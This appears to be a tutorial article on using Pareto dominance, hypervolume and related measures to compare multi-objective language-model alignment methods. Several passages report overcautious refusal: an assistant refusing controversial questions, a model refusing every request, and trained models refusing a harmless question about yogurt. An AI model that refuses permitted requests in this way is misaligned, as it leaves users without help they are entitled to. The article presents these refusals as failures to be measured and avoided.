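# Pareto dominance as a criterion for comparing multi-objective language-model alignment methods

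## What it means for one alignment method to dominate another

One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good by every standard and better by at least one. The relation is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto and is basic to multi-objective optimisation, which deals with conflicting goals. Researchers use it to compare alignment methods, which are ways of training a language model to behave as people want. They score each model's responses on several qualities, called objectives, most often helpfulness (the response does what the user asked) and harmlessness (it neither hurts the user nor helps anyone do harm). Higher scores are better on every objective.

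### Where the scores come from and why they conflict

*A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to align a language model, into three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example responses. Next, they show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and use those choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score r. Training maximises the average of log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, so preferred responses come to score above rejected ones. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its average score, minus a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Some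 newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs.

With two objectives there are two reward models, and a response that scores well on one often scores badly on the other. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) explained in *Constitutional AI* that training for helpfulness makes a model more willing to carry out harmful requests, while training for harmlessness makes it more evasive. Crowdworkers had rewarded their earlier assistant for evasive replies to harmful prompts. That assistant often refused controversial questions, and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request.

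Lee, Cho and Park (2026) measured this conflict in *Which Preferences to Train On?* They took responses from a model that had not been optimised for either objective and checked how often a helpfulness reward model and a harmlessness reward model ranked two responses in the same order. Unrelated scores would agree on half of the pairs, but on two common sets of prompts, these scores agreed on only 26%. Other objectives conflict much less. For summaries of online posts, the scores for summary quality and for faithfulness to the post agreed on about 44% of pairs, which is not far from chance.

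### One point or many

An ordinary alignment method produces one model. Averaging that model's scores over a set of prompts gives one number per objective, so with two objectives we can plot the model as a single point.

A steerable method yields a set of points from one model. The user supplies a preference vector, a list of non-negative weights that sum to one and set how much each objective counts, and the model's behaviour changes with it. Lee and colleagues put the weights at the start of the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." When they asked their trained model which animals one can hunt for fun, with all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks, rabbits and other game. With equal weights it gave a similar list and added advice to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness it declined to answer. Eleven preference vectors give eleven points.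 A developer can also get such a set by training a separate model for each preference vector, but this takes more compute. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, training eleven models took about 102 GPU hours, while training the single steerable model took 9.

Both approaches usually train on a weighted sum of the scores, with the preference vector as the weights. This is linear scalarization.

### The definitions, with four invented methods

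Write aᵢ for method A's score on objective i, and bᵢ for B's. A dominates B if aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one. Take four invented methods, each with one model and scores out of 100:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 65 |
| C | 85 | 50 |
| D (refuses every request) | 0 | 100 |

A dominates B because the two tie on helpfulness and A is 15 points better on harmlessness. A does not strictly dominate B, because strict dominance requires aᵢ > bᵢ on every objective. If B had scored 69 on helpfulness, A would strictly dominate it.

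A and C are incomparable, because each is better than the other on one objective. B and C are also incomparable, even though A dominates B. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option in the table dominates, which here are A, C and D. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2024) gives these standard definitions with the inequalities reversed, because it minimises objectives, whereas alignment researchers maximise scores.

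Papers differ on whether a tie prevents dominance. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026), which ranks language models from users' votes between pairs of responses, uses a "strict Pareto frontier" that excludes a model only if another model is strictly better on every objective. B would stay on that frontier because it ties with A. The method found three models on the strict frontier when the objectives were coding, mathematics and instruction-following.

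### Why use dominance at all

The main reason to compare methods by dominance rather than by a weighted score is that nobody knows the right weights. A parent choosing a homework assistant and a chemist choosing a laboratory assistant will trade helpfulness against harmlessness at different rates, so a developer who serves both has no single correct rate to use.

Suppose each evaluator has a utility function u, a rule that turns a list of scores into one number for how much that evaluator values the method. The functions may differ wildly. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020), a critique of leaderboards for language software, makes only one assumption about their shape, which is that utility never falls when a score improves. That is enough:

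1. Start from B's scores and replace them with A's, one objective at a time. If A dominates B, no replacement lowers a score, so none lowers u, and u(A) ≥ u(B).
2. If u strictly rises with every objective, the replacement on which A is better raises it, and u(A) > u(B).

The first line has "at least as high" rather than "higher" because an evaluator who cares only about helpfulness is indifferent between A and B in the table.

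Conversely, if B beats A on even one objective, an evaluator who puts all the weight on that objective prefers B. So A is at least as good as B for every evaluator exactly when A dominates B or has identical scores. Without choosing weights, one can therefore rank two methods with different scores only when one dominates the other.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes cases where the utility function is unknown during training, or where the user can only choose after seeing the options. In such cases it makes sense to produce a set of options. The Pareto front is useful here because it always contains a best option for any utility function that increases in every objective, as *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. A developer can therefore discard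 B without making any user worse off, but discarding C would leave the users who care most about helpfulness with a worse option.

### What a single weighted average hides

The common alternative is to pick weights, average the scores and rank the methods. With equal weights the four methods score 75, 67.5, 67.5 and 50. B and C come out level. Yet no evaluator has a reason to choose B over A, while C is the best of the four for anyone who puts more than two thirds of the weight on helpfulness. (D comes first for anyone who puts less than two ninths there, and A for everyone in between.)

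Hayes and colleagues object that fixing the weights in advance leaves the decision to engineers, who must guess what the real decision-makers want and how the weights will affect behaviour. They add that a single score explains little afterwards. For example, hearing that the alternative had a value 3.451 lower doesn't help someone understand why a robot broke a vase. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for rankings built from users' votes, arguing in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that one global quality score can systematically misrepresent users who favour different kinds of behaviour.

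Averaging across objectives also requires a common scale. If one reward model's scores run from −2 to 2 and another's from 0 to 100, equal weights will usually give the second much more influence on the average. *Dynaboard* (2021), a benchmarking platform, computes "exchange rates" between metrics, then lets each user change the weights and see how the ranking changes. This works well for users who know what weights they want. Dominance needs no exchange rate because it only compares scores on the same objective.

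A rise in the average does not establish dominance, because the score on one objective can fall while the average rises. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) criticises earlier methods for merely choosing compromises along a fixed front. It reports that its own approach, which rewrites training prompts to call for several qualities at once, raised overall reward by 4.6% on average when training on all the objectives together. Showing that the new models dominate the old ones would require the separate scores for each objective.

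Still, the average has the advantage of always producing a ranking. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) notes that the Pareto approach requires no parameters from the user, so it cannot represent that some objectives matter more than others. When a developer knows the weights, this approach discards useful information.

### Limits of the criterion

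Dominance does not settle trade-offs, which make up most of the hard choices in alignment. It also ignores the size of the gains and losses. If C's harmlessness rose from 50 to 79, C would be 15 points more helpful than A and one point less harmless. Nearly everyone would then pick C, but neither method would dominate the other, just as before.

A method can be undominated because it does best on one objective, even if it does badly on the others. Bai and colleagues observe that an assistant which answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless and completely useless. Method D is the most harmless method in the table, so nothing dominates it, and it sits on the front beside A. The same thing happens elsewhere in machine learning. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* describes a predictive model with a large error and minimal size, which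 remains undominated for many rounds of a search although no user would accept it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) points out that when a leaderboard is built on Pareto fronts, a developer can get a system onto the first front by optimising a single metric and neglecting the rest.

A few changes would remove D from the front. Another method could reach 100 on harmlessness while being of some use, and would then dominate it. One could also set a minimum for helpfulness and discard any method that falls below it. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) builds thresholds of this kind into training, maximising one objective while holding the others above chosen levels. Another option is to change what "harmless" means to the people scoring it. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses,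 which takes away the refuser's advantage. Adding a third objective that penalises over-refusal (declining harmless requests) would not remove D, because D would still be the most harmless of the four, even though it would do terribly on the new objective.

The argument from unknown weights also has premises that can fail, including that evaluators want more of what the score measures. Lee and colleagues found that some of their trained models refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a second reward model, not used in training, penalised them. Few users want more of the "harmlessness" that the first model rewarded, so a method could dominate another on that score and be worse for almost everybody.

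Researchers normally compare mean scores, so the two-line proof covers only evaluators whose utility depends on those means. Hayes and colleagues distinguish this case from one in which utility comes from a single outcome, as it does for a patient undergoing one course of treatment. Suppose two methods are equally helpful. The first scores 100 on harmlessness for nine prompts in ten and 0 for the tenth, a mean of 90. The second scores 85 every time. The first dominates on means, but an evaluator for whom any response below 50 is a disaster should choose the second.

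### Adding and removing objectives

Whether one method dominates another depends on which objectives are included. If harmlessness is removed from the table, C dominates A, although the two were previously incomparable. With only one objective left, dominance just means a higher score. If brevity is instead added as a third objective, with scores of 40 for A and 60 for B, A no longer dominates B. Emmerich and Deutz give the example of a BMW that dominates a stretch limousine because it is cheaper and faster, but no longer does if the buyer also wants a long car.

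Adding objectives can remove dominance between two methods, but it cannot create dominance between methods that were incomparable, because each still beats the other on at least one of the original objectives. Chen, Li and Yao (2016), in *Dynamic Multi-Objectives Optimization with a Changing Number of Objectives*, state the general result as a theorem that when the number of objectives grows, the old Pareto front is a subset of the new one. The theorem needs an exception for exact ties, because two methods with identical scores can both be on the front, and a new objective on which they differ will remove the worse one.

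With enough objectives, nearly every method is undominated. If a separate fair coin flip decided which of two methods was better on each of m objectives, the chance that one dominated the other would be 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, which is one half for two objectives, one in 16 for five and one in 512 for ten. Conflict between the objectives lowers the chance further. Lee and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness agreed on 26% of response pairs, so, ties aside, one response dominated the other in about a quarter of pairs, compared with the half expected if the scores were independent. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* warns that a leaderboard with many scores and few systems can end up with every system on a single Pareto front, and recommends adding scores only along with more systems.

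Whether one method dominates another depends on which objectives are compared, and researchers usually choose these themselves. They can leave out an objective on which their method loses and then report dominance. If their method is dominated, they can usually add an objective on which it wins, so that it no longer counts as dominated. A dominance claim is more convincing if the researchers chose the objectives before they saw the results.

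### Three claims that sound alike

Papers on alignment tend to use "A dominates B", "A lies on the front" and "A's front is better than B's front" interchangeably, although none of these claims implies either of the others.

Dominance is a relation between two options, while being on the Pareto front depends on all the options in the set. In the table, D is on the front even though it dominates nothing. If a fifth method with scores of 75 and 85 were added, A would still dominate B but would no longer be on the front. The set in an experiment contains only the methods tested, while in a theorem it usually contains every model that the training could in principle produce, which is a much more demanding comparison.

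A model that maximises a weighted sum of the objectives, with every weight above zero, is on the Pareto front of the models it was chosen from, since any model that dominated it would have a higher sum. Real training rarely finds the true maximum, so authors tend to prove something weaker. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, prove that their algorithm converges to a Pareto stationary point. At such a point, the directions of improvement for the separate objectives cancel out under some set of weights, so to a first approximation no small adjustment of the model improves all of them at once. They describe this as a necessary condition for Pareto optimality, but it is not sufficient, because a quite different model could still dominate one that meets it. Their claim that the method outperforms its rivals rests on their experiments, not on the theorem.

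The claim about fronts compares two sets of points, normally from two steerable methods, using a rule such as hypervolume, the area that a set of points dominates. Lee and colleagues write that their method attains the best front on most tasks, traces the outermost front on two assistant datasets, and "dominates the other single-model methods" across the range of preference vectors. The last claim is much stronger than the others. They also call the method comparable to its strongest rival on the trade-off between humour and helpfulness. It could still have the larger hypervolume there, but it could not dominate that rival throughout.

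One method's Pareto front can be better overall than another's and still be worse at one end. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method consistently achieves "better Pareto trade-offs" than existing ones. But in safety training with most of the weight on harmlessness, the method scored slightly lower on harmlessness than rival methods and substantially higher on helpfulness, so at those weights the methods are incomparable. Many users would accept that trade-off, but an evaluator who cared almost only about harmlessness could reasonably choose one of the rival methods.

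## The mathematics of comparing sets of trade-offs

A steerable method produces a set of points, so comparing two such methods requires a definition of dominance between sets. Even when every score is known exactly, many pairs of sets are incomparable, and the measures that papers use to rank them can put the same two sets in opposite orders. Noise in the scores also distorts all the usual measures of a front.

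### Dominance between sets

Researchers who design search algorithms met this problem long before alignment researchers did, because their algorithms also return a set of trade-offs. Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003), in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, discard any point that another point in the same set dominates, and then define four relations, from strongest to weakest:

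- A strictly dominates B if, for every point in B, A has a point that is better on every objective.
- A dominates B if, for every point in B, A has a point that dominates it.
- A is better than B if, for every point in B, A has a point at least as good on every objective, and the two sets are not identical.
- A weakly dominates B if it is better than B or identical to it.

Most papers implicitly use the "better" relation when they call one front superior to another. If a developer adds one undominated point to a front, the new front is better than the old one but does not dominate it, because the two share points.

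The argument from unknown weights also applies to sets. If A is better than B, then A has a point at least as good on every objective as a user's favorite point in B, so the user loses nothing by choosing from A. Conversely, if B has a point that no point in A can match or exceed on every objective, a user whose only requirement is to reach those scores should choose B.

The definition does not depend on which preference vector produced each point. A steerable method could therefore have the better front even if it produces its most harmless behaviour for users who asked for helpfulness.

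Two new invented methods, A and B, are incomparable because neither set of points weakly dominates the other. With helpfulness written first and harmlessness second, A is steerable and has the points (1, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 1), while B has the single point (3.5, 3.5). B's point strictly dominates (3, 3), but B does not weakly dominate A because its point is less harmless than (1, 4) and less helpful than (4, 1). A does not weakly dominate B because none of A's points reaches 3.5 on both objectives.

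### Why no list of scores settles the matter

Zitzler and colleagues proved that a few numbers computed for each front, such as its closeness to the ideal and its variety, cannot in general determine which front is better. With two or more objectives, no rule for comparing finite lists of numbers, each list computed from one front alone, can return "better" in exactly the cases where one front is better than the other.

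Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2002) gave the proof in a technical report of the same title. The proof starts from a downward-sloping line. Moving along the line always improves one objective and worsens the other, so no point on it dominates another, and any set of its points is a valid front.

1. Suppose the rule works, and two different collections F and G have the same list of numbers. One of them, say F, has a point z that the other lacks.
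2. If F has other points as well, F is better than z alone, so the rule returns "better" for F against z.
3. G has the same numbers as F, so the rule also returns "better" for G against z. This is wrong, because nothing in G matches z. (A similar argument covers two collections of one point each.)
4. Every collection therefore needs its own list of numbers. But a line has more collections of points than there are finite lists of numbers, by a standard result of set theory, so there are not enough lists to go round.

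This argument requires fronts of unlimited size, while an alignment experiment might compare sets of five or eleven points. The technical report shows that one number is enough for sets of limited size, because the digits of every point's coordinates can be interleaved into a single long decimal. Anyone can recover the whole set from that decimal, but the size of the decimal is unrelated to the quality of the set.

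A second theorem matters more in practice. Suppose we assign numbers to each set so that one set weakly dominates another exactly when none of its numbers is lower. We then need at least as many numbers as objectives, even to compare single points. For example, if we use one number for two objectives, either (1, 4) or (4, 1) must get a number at least as high as the other's. By this rule it would weakly dominate the other, but neither point does. A single front-quality score per method therefore cannot establish dominance.

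A number computed from both sets together can show that one set is better than the other. One such measure, coverage, is the share of B's points that some point in A matches or beats on every objective. If A covers all of B, and B does not cover all of A, then A is better. Another is the additive epsilon indicator, the smallest amount we must add to all of A's scores for A to weakly dominate B. If it is zero or less for A against B, and positive for B against A, then A is better. In the example it is 0.5 in both directions, because A needs half a point more to match (3.5, 3.5), and B needs half a point more to match (1, 4) and (4, 1). The indicator also measures how far each method is from dominating the other.

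The drawback of pairwise measures is that they require many values. Comparing ten methods takes 90 values with a pairwise measure, but only ten with a measure that scores each set alone.

### Pareto compliance and hypervolume

A measure that scores each set separately can still be consistent with dominance. It is Pareto-compliant if it gives set A a strictly better value than set B whenever A is better than B under dominance. *Multi-Objective Archiving* (2023) distinguishes this from weak compliance, where the measure never ranks the better set lower but may give both sets the same value.

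If set A has a higher value than set B on a compliant measure, B cannot be better than A, but A may be either better than B or incomparable with it. Measures without this property support even weaker conclusions. Zitzler and colleagues point out that one set can score better on several of them at once even when the other set dominates it.

Hypervolume is the best-known compliant measure. Choose a reference point r that is worse than every point in the sets on every objective. The hypervolume of a set S is the size of the region

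{x : r ≤ x ≤ s for some s in S},

where the inequalities hold on each objective separately. With two objectives, each point is the upper right corner of a rectangle whose lower left corner is r, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together, counting overlaps once.

With r at (0, 0), we can cut A's region into three vertical strips. The first has width 1 and height 4, the second width 2 and height 3, and the third width 1 and height 1, for a total area of 4 + 6 + 1 = 11. B's region is a square of area 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25, which is larger than A's.

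With r at (−2, −2), A's strips have areas 3 × 6, 2 × 5 and 1 × 3, or 31 in total. B's square has area 5.5 × 5.5 = 30.25, so A now leads, although the models are the same as before.

For a reference point at (−d, −d), A's hypervolume is d² + 8d + 11 and B's is d² + 7d + 12.25, so A's is larger only when d exceeds 1.25. Moving the reference point away adds a strip along each axis, and the strip's length depends on the set's best score on that objective, which is 4 on both objectives for A and 3.5 on both for B. Extreme points therefore count for more when the reference point is distant than when it is close. With the reference point at (1, 1), A's two extreme points contribute nothing, and the hypervolume is 4 for A and 6.25 for B.

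If two permitted reference points rank A and B in opposite orders, the methods must be incomparable, because if either were better, it would have the larger hypervolume from every permitted reference point. If several reference points give the same ranking, the lead depends less on the choice of reference point, but this does not prove dominance.

Compliance fails unless the reference point is worse than every point on every objective. For example, the method that refuses every request scores 0 on helpfulness and 100 on harmlessness, so its rectangle measured from (0, 0) has no width. Adding it to another method's front can make that front better in Zitzler and colleagues' sense without increasing the hypervolume.

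Unlike a weighted average, hypervolume does not require the objectives to share a common scale. Doubling the scale of one objective and moving the reference point to match doubles every method's hypervolume, so the ranking stays the same.

### How papers choose the reference point

*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents a steerable method for language models and defines its reference point as a fixed point that all solutions dominate. Both (0, 0) and (−2, −2) fit that definition in the example, so readers would need the actual coordinates to know how heavily the measure rewards extremes.

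*Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) sets the reference point through a rescaling. The method trains several versions of a model together to maximise their joint hypervolume. Each version's raw score on an objective is a reward-weighted average of log-probabilities, which can be a large negative number. The method adds a constant z to each score, divides by z, replaces negative results with 0, and measures hypervolume from (0, 0). In the original units, this puts the reference point at −z on every objective. The paper describes z as a tunable parameter, and tuning it also changes how much an extreme version adds to the hypervolume.

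A third option is to use the model before alignment training as the reference. *APEX* (2026), a paper on text-to-image models, computes each model's hypervolume by multiplying its improvements over the base model on four objectives. A model trained only to render legible text raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92, but its hypervolume was zero because its image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 4.06 and its aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.32. This reference sensibly gives credit only to models that improve on every objective, but a drop of 0.01 on one objective can reduce the hypervolume to zero despite a large gain on another. A higher hypervolume also doesn't imply dominance. The paper's own method scored about eleven times as high as training with fixed equal weights, but the fixed-weight model rendered text more accurately, so neither model dominates the other.

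Emmerich and Deutz mention newer versions of hypervolume that need no reference point. These remove one arbitrary choice, but the impossibility theorem applies to them too.

A large hypervolume may not be what a decision-maker wants. Jiang, Huang and Li (2026) argue in *Do We Really Need to Approach the Entire Pareto Front* that a decision-maker eventually deploys one solution, however many good ones are available. A varied set can have a larger hypervolume than a single point that the decision-maker would prefer to everything in that set. This objection is strong when a developer will release one fixed model for everyone, but weaker for a steerable method whose users actually choose different points.

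### Other measures of a front

**Inverted generational distance (IGD)** is the average distance from each of a list of target points, which represent the ideal front, to the nearest point in the method's set. Lower is better, and a set scores better when it is closer to the ideal front and covers more of it. Branke (2023) notes in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* that this front is unknown for real-world problems. A common substitute is to pool the undominated points of all the methods tested, which makes each method's score depend on the other methods tested.

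In the example, the pooled targets are (1, 4), (3.5, 3.5) and (4, 1). B's distance to (1, 4) is 2.55, mostly because B is 2.5 points more helpful than the target. IGD treats that surplus as error, so it is not Pareto-compliant. If (1, 4) were the only target, IGD would rank a method at (1, 3) above B, even though B strictly dominates that method.

**IGD+** fixes this by counting only shortfalls. B then misses (1, 4) by only 0.5, on harmlessness. Branke lists IGD+ and hypervolume as the only two known Pareto-compliant measures, while *Multi-Objective Archiving* classes IGD+ as only weakly compliant. The weaker classification is correct when the list of targets is finite, because two sets that both reach every target tie at zero even if one of them has an additional undominated point.

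**The R2 measure** uses simulated users instead of target points. Each user has a randomly drawn preference vector and picks the point in the set with the highest weighted score, and R2 is the average of those scores. It is weakly compliant and easy to interpret, but it requires an assumption about how common each preference is. If all weights are equally likely, B scores 3.5 and A scores 3.33. Users who put less than one sixth or more than five sixths of the weight on helpfulness do better with A, so A can score higher if most users have such preferences. When the utility functions are weighted sums, points that no weighted sum would select also don't raise the R2 score, a problem that other utility functions avoid.

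**The average preference-weighted score**, which Zhong and colleagues call the inner product, is designed for steerable methods. It is the sum of the model's scores, weighted by the preference vector the model was given, averaged over many such vectors. R2 uses the best point in the set for each preference vector, while the inner product uses the point the model actually returns. The inner product therefore can't exceed R2 over the same preference vectors, and the gap between them is the average score lost when the model returns a point that isn't the best one for the user's preferences.

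Suppose we test A with all the weight on harmlessness, then equal weights, then all the weight on helpfulness. If it returns (1, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 1) in that order, the weighted scores are 4, 3 and 4, an average of 3.67. If it returns them in the reverse order, the average falls to 1.67 but the hypervolume stays at 11, so hypervolume cannot detect this failure.

The inner product is sensitive to the scales of the objectives and to the choice of preference vectors. A scores higher than B with three vectors, but B scores higher when the weights are spread evenly, because two of the three vectors are extremes. Covering the preferences properly also takes more computation as objectives are added. Zhong and colleagues used 21 preference vectors for three objectives, in steps of 0.2, but needed 715 for ten objectives, even in coarser steps of 0.25.

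**The worst-served preference** is the lowest preference-weighted score across the tested preference vectors. A method that serves some users badly scores low on this measure, even if its average is high. Under A, the user who weights the objectives equally is worst off, with a score of 3, while B gives every user 3.5. The measure doesn't change when scores improve only for other users, and a low value may only mean that one objective's reward model gives low scores to all responses.

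**Spread measures** describe how a method's points are arranged. Zhong and colleagues report sparsity, which is based on the average squared distance between neighbouring points, and spacing, which is the standard deviation of each point's distance to its nearest neighbour. Lower is supposed to be better on both, but neither measures quality, because subtracting 2 from every score in A leaves both unchanged. A steerable method that ignored the preference vector and returned the same point every time would even get a perfect zero on both. Zitzler and colleagues found that the diversity measures they reviewed permit no conclusion about dominance, since the better of two sets may have a higher, lower or equal value.

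The numbers for the example show how much the comparison depends on the choice of measure. IGD and IGD+ use the pooled targets, and we assume that A returns the right point for each preference vector.

| Measure | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 11 | 12.25 | B |
| Hypervolume from (−2, −2) | 31 | 30.25 | A |
| IGD (lower is better) | 0.24 | 1.70 | A |
| IGD+ (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.33 | A |
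| R2, all weights equally likely | 3.33 | 3.50 | B |
| Average preference-weighted score, three vectors | 3.67 | 3.50 | A |
| Worst-served preference, same three vectors | 3.00 | 3.50 | B |

An author who favoured either method could find a respectable measure on which it wins.

### What weighted sums cannot reach

Linear scalarization, which trains a model on a weighted sum of its objectives, can miss points on the Pareto front whatever the weights. Suppose there are three models. A scores 90 for helpfulness and 30 for harmlessness, B scores 30 and 90, and C scores 55 on both. None dominates another, so all three are on the front. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, the weighted sum is 30 + 60w for A, 90 − 60w for B, and 55 for C. The larger of A's and B's sums is always at least 60, so no choice of weights selects C.

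Geometrically, maximising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line outwards, at an angle set by the weights, until it is about to leave the set of available points. The last point it touches is one where the set bulges outwards. Where the front bends inwards, the line leaves the points in the bend before it leaves those on either side, so no choice of weights selects the points in the bend.

Some users would prefer the middling model because they judge a model by the lower of its two average scores, which is 55 for this model and 30 for each of the others. Tchebycheff scalarization, a different training target, can find it. This method sets an ideal score for each objective, multiplies each shortfall by that objective's weight, and minimises the largest result. With ideals of 100 and equal weights, the middling model's largest weighted shortfall is 22.5, against 35 for each of the others,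 so the method selects it. With suitable weights, it can select any point on a front. Zhong and colleagues tried both kinds of scalarization, but found Tchebycheff less suitable for reinforcement learning because the maximum reward is hard to determine.

A 2026 workshop paper, *Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment*, reports that this problem occurs in language models trained for helpfulness and harmlessness. It calls the failure to recover inward-bending regions the "geometric gap". It also identifies an "optimization gap", in which the objectives pull the model's parameters in conflicting directions and its behaviour becomes fragmented across preferences. In its experiments, fixing only one gap was not enough. The paper evaluates a training framework aimed at both, which combines meta-learning (training a model to adapt quickly) with a scalarization suited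 to the shape of the front.

Theoretical work appears to contradict the geometric gap. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves, for reinforcement learning in general, that when policies can randomise their actions, the attainable average scores form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the scores. Zhong and colleagues make a similar argument for language models and conclude that linear scalarization can recover the entire front.

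Their theorem assumes that the model can represent every possible distribution over responses and that training finds the true maximum for every preference vector. They call these assumptions easy to satisfy, which seems optimistic. A real network with a limited number of parameters may be unable to represent some of the mixtures that fill in the dents, and training may miss others. The set of models that a particular training procedure can produce may therefore well have dents, even though the set of all conceivable models has none.

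Even when the front has no dents, a weighted sum can give poor control over the trade-off. Suppose part of the front is a straight line between the bold and cautious models. At equal weights, every point on that line scores 60, so the training target gives no reason to prefer the balanced ones. A slight change in the weights then makes one end the only optimum, so a user making small adjustments could see the model jump from bold to cautious. The usual penalty for moving far from the starting model counteracts this, because it makes the best policy unique and lets it change gradually with the weights.

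### The coin-toss baseline

The randomization that removes the dents also provides a baseline for steerable methods. A system can combine two existing models by sending each incoming prompt to the first with probability p and to the second otherwise. On every prompt, the expected score for each objective is p times the first model's score plus (1 − p) times the second's, so the same is true of the averages over all prompts. Changing p moves the system's expected scores along the straight line between the two models' scores, with no further training.

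Using a fair coin to choose between the bold and cautious models for each prompt gives an expected score of 60 on both objectives, which strictly dominates the middling model. Sending a random three quarters of prompts to the bold model and the rest to the cautious one gives expected scores of 75 for helpfulness and 45 for harmlessness. If part of a steerable method's front falls below the straight line between its two ends, a suitably weighted coin toss between those ends dominates that part on average scores, so the extra training there has not improved on random choice. Random choice is a weak baseline because it ignores the prompt's content. A system that sent dangerous questions to the cautious model and harmless ones to the bold model should do better.

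In reinforcement learning, such a combination is called a mixture policy. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) credits the technique to *Constructing Stochastic Mixture Policies for Episodic Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2009). According to the survey, one can mix any number of policies, but they should be neighbours on the outer surface, since a mixture of distant ones may fall inside it. In the earlier example, choosing between A's two extreme points with a fair coin gives (2.5, 2.5) on average, which is worse than the (3, 3) that A already has.

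*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a numerical example with two objectives, one of which is mission success. Choosing one policy with probability 0.65 and another with probability 0.35 at the start of each attempt gives mean scores of 0.9025 and −13.225. A third policy, which is deterministic, scores worse on both objectives.

If coin tosses between points are allowed, A's points and their mixtures together weakly dominate B exactly when A's best weighted score is at least as high as B's for every preference vector. In the example, they still don't weakly dominate B, because B's best weighted score is higher whenever the weight on helpfulness is between one sixth and five sixths. B doesn't dominate A either, so the two sets remain incomparable.

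Mixtures can also help people who want balanced scores. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that some randomised policy does at least as well as the best deterministic one under concave measures of welfare, which favour balance. Suppose only the bold and cautious models are available, and a user cares about the lower of the two average scores. That user gets 30 from either model alone, but 60 by choosing between them with a fair coin.

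A mixture balances the objectives only on average, though. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) notes that a mixture delivers the intended scores over a large number of runs, and *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* cautions that such varied behaviour does not suit every use. This can be a serious problem in alignment. If the bold model will explain how to make a poison and the cautious model will not, picking between them by a fair coin toss for each request means that about half of such requests are answered, and someone who asks ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one answer. The middling model might refuse every time, so a developer could reasonably prefer it even though the coin toss dominates it on average scores.

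## Testing for dominance on a finite set of prompts

Researchers score a model on a few hundred or a few thousand prompts and use the averages to judge how it would do on other prompts. The averages depend partly on chance, so if researchers compare them directly, one method will often appear to dominate another that is equally good.

### Dominance by chance

Suppose A and B are copies of the same model, and we measure the average helpfulness and harmlessness of each with independent noise. Each copy is equally likely to lead on each objective, so one appears to dominate the other in 50% of such experiments. With m objectives, the probability is 2¹⁻ᵐ.

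Using more prompts does not lower this probability. It shrinks the gap between the two averages, but dominance ignores the size of the gap.

The errors on two objectives are often correlated because both scores come from the same responses. If the errors are normally distributed with correlation r, the probability that one of two identical models appears to dominate the other is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That is 67% when r is 0.5, as it might be if both reward models gave long answers higher scores, and 33% when r is −0.5. Conflict between the objectives therefore makes false dominance less likely. Lee and colleagues' two scores agreed on only 26% of response pairs. If those scores were normally distributed and the only noise came from sampling responses, false dominance would also occur in about 26% of experiments. This advantage disappears when researchers measure helpfulness and harmlessness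 on different sets of prompts, because the errors are then independent.

Adding baselines makes a false finding of dominance over at least one of them more likely. With two objectives and independent noise, a new method that is identical to five baselines has a 59% chance of appearing to dominate at least one of them, but only a 3% chance of appearing to dominate all five.

Many papers do nothing to rule this out. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher et al., 2025) found that the share of text-generation papers using statistical inference fell from 32.6% in 2022 to 28.0% in 2024. A blog post, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, puts the share at 16% for a set of 445 benchmark papers.

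### Where the noise comes from

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger population of possible prompts. The score on prompt i is sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the average score the model would get if it answered that prompt many times, and εᵢ is the luck of one particular response. If σᵢ² is the variance of εᵢ, the variance of the average score over n prompts is

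(Var(x) + E[σᵢ²]) / n.

The standard error of the average score is the square root of its variance, and researchers can estimate it by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √n, where n is the number of prompts. The true average lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one about 95% of the time.

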